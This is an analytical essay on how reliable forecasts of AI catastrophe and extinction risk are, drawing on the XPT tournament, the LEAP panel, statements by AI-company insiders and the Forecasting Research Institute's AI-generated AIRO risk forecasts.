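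Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and those forecasts were right, the chance that none of the events would happen is below 5%. So a habit of inflating rare risks is detectable if the forecaster's record includes enough resolved questions about rare events.

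Detecting an error in one particular forecast is harder. The AI experts' 3% forecast for AI extinction would look doubtful at the same 5% level only if about 100 independent events, each given a 3% chance, all failed to happen. For the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would take nearly 800 events, each given a 0.38% chance. Even 100 non-events would favour 0.38% over 3% by a factor of only about 14. AI extinction is a single case that runs until 2100, and nobody would be left to grade the forecasts if it happened.

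A good record on other rare events would therefore be only indirect evidence about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe this forecast, because skill with elections has so little to do with aliens. No number of questions about coups, epidemics and floods can establish whether skill at forecasting them is more relevant to AI than skill with elections is to aliens.

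### Are the published figures likely to be too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the scoring pushes forecasts upwards. They say that because the log score penalizes underestimates so heavily, someone who is unsure should report the higher end of their range. But the best report is the mean of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The mean can look exaggerated when the risk is probably tiny, but it is the right probability for a person with those beliefs.

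They argue more convincingly that reciprocal scoring could make forecasts agree more closely without anyone having learned anything. Now that the XPT's medians are public, participants in a future tournament could start from those numbers when predicting one another's answers, and adjust them only slightly. The spread in 2022 was still very wide. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

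Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low. They hold that people who want to restrict others' freedom, such as by limiting open AI models, must first justify their estimates. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. A commenter on their essay asked how they could also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

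Defenders of risk forecasts also reply more broadly that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" or "urgent" has estimated it, and that a number is easier to check. Suppose someone puts AI extinction at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid, and says that such an attack would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers contradict each other, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the overall estimate. If they had only called the risk "negligible", the contradiction could have gone unnoticed.

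Defenders also point out that forecasts can be useful for events without close precedents. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. This is a good argument for forecasting the warning signs of an AI disaster, but a weaker one for trusting an estimate of the risk by 2100, because the Ukraine forecasters could watch troops gather and learned the outcome within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

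### Can forecasters get better at tiny probabilities?

Tetlock, Karger and Atanasov proposed several remedies in 2022, including a switch from Brier to log scoring. But detecting a forecaster like G takes about as many questions under either rule.

They also proposed conditional trees, in which forecasters break a disaster into steps and estimate the chance of each one given the steps before it. Each estimate then stays in a range that people are used to, even if the product is tiny. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives an example of how this can go wrong. In 2015 Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%, by assuming six hurdles and a 50% chance of clearing each, but Trump won. In titotal's view, the most likely mistake was treating the hurdles as independent, when a candidate who clears several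 of them is probably strong enough to clear the next. A conditional tree allows for this only if forecasters raise their later estimates to account for the earlier successes.

Finally, participants would practise on simulated worlds, where the organisers know the true probabilities and can give feedback on forecasts below 1%. Some of these worlds would be stable, and others would contain feedback loops that could get out of control. The proposal includes the caveat that training in one subject rarely carries over to another, as a century of research has shown. The same problem arises when an election forecaster makes forecasts about aliens.

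Some scholars want to go further and penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimating could do far more harm. Tetlock, Karger and Atanasov oppose this. They expect it to confuse forecasters and damage the credibility of the research, and they would rather give policymakers honest probabilities and let them decide how cautious to be. If policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should explain why a smaller risk can matter instead of raising the forecast to get their attention. This seems right, because once policymakers know that forecasters have an incentive to inflate their estimates, they have to guess how much to lower them.

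### How much does the wording matter?

Before forecasters can get better at estimating tiny probabilities, researchers need to know whether the numbers forecasters give reflect what they believe. FRI's public survey gives reason to doubt it, because answers given as percentages differed greatly from answers given as odds. When 912 college graduates were asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, FRI gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The gap was about as wide for extinction in general.

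titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind first, and notes that it could work in either direction. Odds may make people think of lotteries, while percentages may make them think of numbers between 1 and 100. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of hundreds or more, but the survey can't show which.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the format and the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which had the larger effect. A commenter on FRI's announcement suggested separating them by showing some people rare events as percentages and others common events as odds. FRI did try removing the least likely examples, and Karger said in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris that several respondents then picked the lowest number on offer. They may have had no particular figure in mind and meant only that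 the risk was very low.

People can also give too high a number out of modesty. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't erupt in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. He left a lot of probability for surprises because he isn't an expert, but a non-expert can still know that such eruptions are extremely rare.

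It is uncertain how far this applies to the XPT, because when Karger gave the interview in 2024, FRI had not yet repeated the survey experiment with superforecasters or experts. These groups may be less affected than the public, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate about 600-fold, far more than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

FRI has started to study the problem directly. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes plans to test whether top forecasters can estimate tiny probabilities consistently, and accurately in simulated worlds. The plans also include asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, in an experiment led by Atanasov, some ways of asking for forecasts were producing more accurate answers than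 others. But the experiment had forecasts from only a few hundred people so far, and he didn't yet know which methods worked well.

Karger tried one of them on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. Researchers could check this improvement because death records exist for stings, but Karger acknowledged that it is hard to know how much such tests reveal about risks with no base rate.

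## What have events since 2022 shown about the forecasters?

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the XPT's forecasts against real outcomes. It counts 172 questions in total, presumably by counting each date and part of the 59 main questions separately. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from September 2025, gives the results.

The biggest surprises were in AI. Participants had forecast AI scores on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They had also forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows how much probability each group had put on the actual outcomes.

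| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result wouldn't prove much by itself, but four misses in the same direction are better evidence that superforecasters left too little probability for fast progress. The experts were also too cautious, but they gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

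Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this should count in the experts' favour. Multiplied together, the experts' four probabilities come to about 0.2% and the superforecasters' to about 0.003%. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models would improve, and anyone who misjudged that would probably have been wrong about all of them. If we treat them as a single surprise, the ratio falls to between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

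### Why did the two groups tie overall?

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and here the experts did worse. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. If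 so, their better AI forecasts owe less to understanding AI than a reader might infer from the table.

Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat either of two simple rules: predicting no change, and extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, but not the trend rule.

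The "no change" rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Sempere (2023) had pointed out the problem with this kind of success in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will take 50 years on average to arrive, and until then people who say 2% will have a worse record than people who say roughly 0%.

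The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their forecasts of various risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck could hide a modest relationship, but the result doesn't support the idea that good short-run forecasters are right to be less worried. Skilled forecasters also disagree with each other. Sempere notes that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more change from AI than the superforecasters FRI had picked.

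### Did forecasters learn to expect faster progress?

XPT participants made their forecasts just before ChatGPT came out, so they might have done better with a few more years of evidence. FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its forecasts and others with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

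Todd forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

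Forecasts about original mathematics were even further off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. As many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it together (Klainerman, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). By that autumn, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), AI had also helped solve ten of the 49 open problems that accompany FrontierMath, and it solved five of those without human help.

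Forecasters were still underestimating AI progress a few months before the Navier–Stokes result. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail there.

Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too fast. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for AI's FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But respondents underestimated AI's score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025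 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd acknowledges. So they predicted AI's economic effects much better than its abilities. An AI catastrophe depends on both AI's abilities and what happens when people use it, and the recent surprises were mostly about its abilities.

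Superforecasters now think AI will be more important than they once did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, reports that the outcome they most often rated most likely was AI being "the technology of the century", up from "technology of the decade" in the panel's first survey. The XPT will provide another test in 2030, when it resolves a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

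### How much does faster progress raise the risk?

In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel for the probability of an AI catastrophe, defined much as in the XPT as AI directly killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the experts' median forecasts, overall and for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The scenario forecasts come from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the overall forecasts from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

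| LEAP experts, 2026 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures let us estimate how much a mistake about the speed of progress matters. Suppose someone accepts the experts' estimates for 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. They ignore the possibilities in between and give rapid progress a 10% chance. Their estimate of the overall risk is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%. If they raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, their estimate rises to 6%. Making rapid progress five times as likely only about doubles the estimated risk.

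Superforecasters' answers also suggest that the speed of AI progress is only part of the disagreement. Even when FRI asked them to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median forecast of extinction stayed far below the experts'. Someone could therefore admit they were badly wrong about AI progress and still think extinction very unlikely. But they should be somewhat less confident of that if their reasons included a general belief that technology changes the world slowly.

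Panel members who worried about rapid progress argued that it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Others doubted that a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

The panel's 5% for 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT. This adds to the suspicion that the XPT attracted unusually worried experts. It doesn't show that experts have become less worried, since FRI surveyed different people. FRI's account of the 2026 survey doesn't include superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether their estimate has changed from 2.13% in 2022.

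It does give their forecast for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, higher than the experts' 62%. Superforecasters evidently don't think AI is harmless, so a low forecast of catastrophe from them would mostly reflect doubt that the harm could grow so large.

The word "catastrophic" can also refer to much smaller events. Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The study's announcement, *New paper*, reports that experts put the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" above 10%, where "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, so this estimate doesn't conflict with LEAP's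 much lower figures.

### Why are people at AI companies more worried?

Some people at AI companies give much higher estimates, even for human extinction. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade above 10%. The LEAP experts gave a 2% chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050, so Hubinger's figure is more than five times theirs, for a worse outcome in less time. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes an estimate of 25% within the next few decades to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

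Others warn without giving a precise forecast. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

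Company insiders can see unreleased models, and their leaders have been good at predicting progress. Those are reasons to take them seriously about how soon dangerous AI might arrive. They are much weaker reasons to trust them on whether such AI would kill everyone, because Todd's comparison didn't test that. The insiders making these predictions also chose to speak publicly, and their colleagues may be less worried. Harford suspects that such predictions are partly meant to attract attention, though they could still be right.

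### Can AI forecasters give a better answer?

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that publishes AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks. The forecasts update weekly, and each model searches the web, chooses its sources and writes a short rationale (FRI, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). At launch, AIRO reported the median forecast of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

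On 10 September, AIRO put the chance of an AI catastrophe, again meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity, at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. All three figures are higher than the LEAP experts', and the last two are more than double. Estimates from the individual models differed widely. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. In October, Harford reported AIRO's 2050 estimate as less than 5%, so the estimate had moved noticeably within weeks.

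The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) takes these forecasts seriously mainly because AI has caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of ordinary forecasting. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by FRI in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Some of the benchmark's questions concern data such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. FRI acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, and that its method for comparing them with newer AI forecasts grows less reliable over time.

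Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams. But a newer contest was also close. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. A year earlier the professionals had won by 20 points.

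AI may therefore be about as good as the best humans at ordinary forecasting, but that does little to support AIRO's 12.3%. Superforecasters' own record doesn't show that they can estimate tiny probabilities, so matching that record can't show that AI models can. The XPT also found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk. If equal accuracy on ordinary questions validated AIRO's figure for 2100, it would also validate the superforecasters' 2.13%, but AIRO's figure is nearly six times as high.

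On market questions, ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the price they saw, and the superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest. A forecaster can do well on these questions by staying near a good price. AIRO can't offer this help, because there is no comparable price for a catastrophe by 2100, only published estimates. AIRO's models can find those online and may just be repeating them. Their 12.3% is very close to the 12% from the XPT's AI experts, though this could be a coincidence.

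AIRO also does not use the systems that did best on ForecastBench. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with its own system for finding and filtering news. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind such specialised forecasters. de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much. These faults may matter little on an ordinary question, but either could change a very small probability several-fold.

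AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. When each model assumed a high score for the best AI in six months' time, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. This figure warrants caution for two reasons. Alexander writes that when FRI tested AI models on such "if" questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. AI forecasters, like human ones, have also underestimated AI progress.

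AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms will be easier to check. It estimates the chance that AI incidents will cause various levels of damage, one of which is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in losses. Harford suggests that such losses could be evidence about larger risks. If AI incidents became much more frequent or severe than the models had forecast, there would be reason to doubt their low figure for 2030, years before anyone could check the one for 2100.
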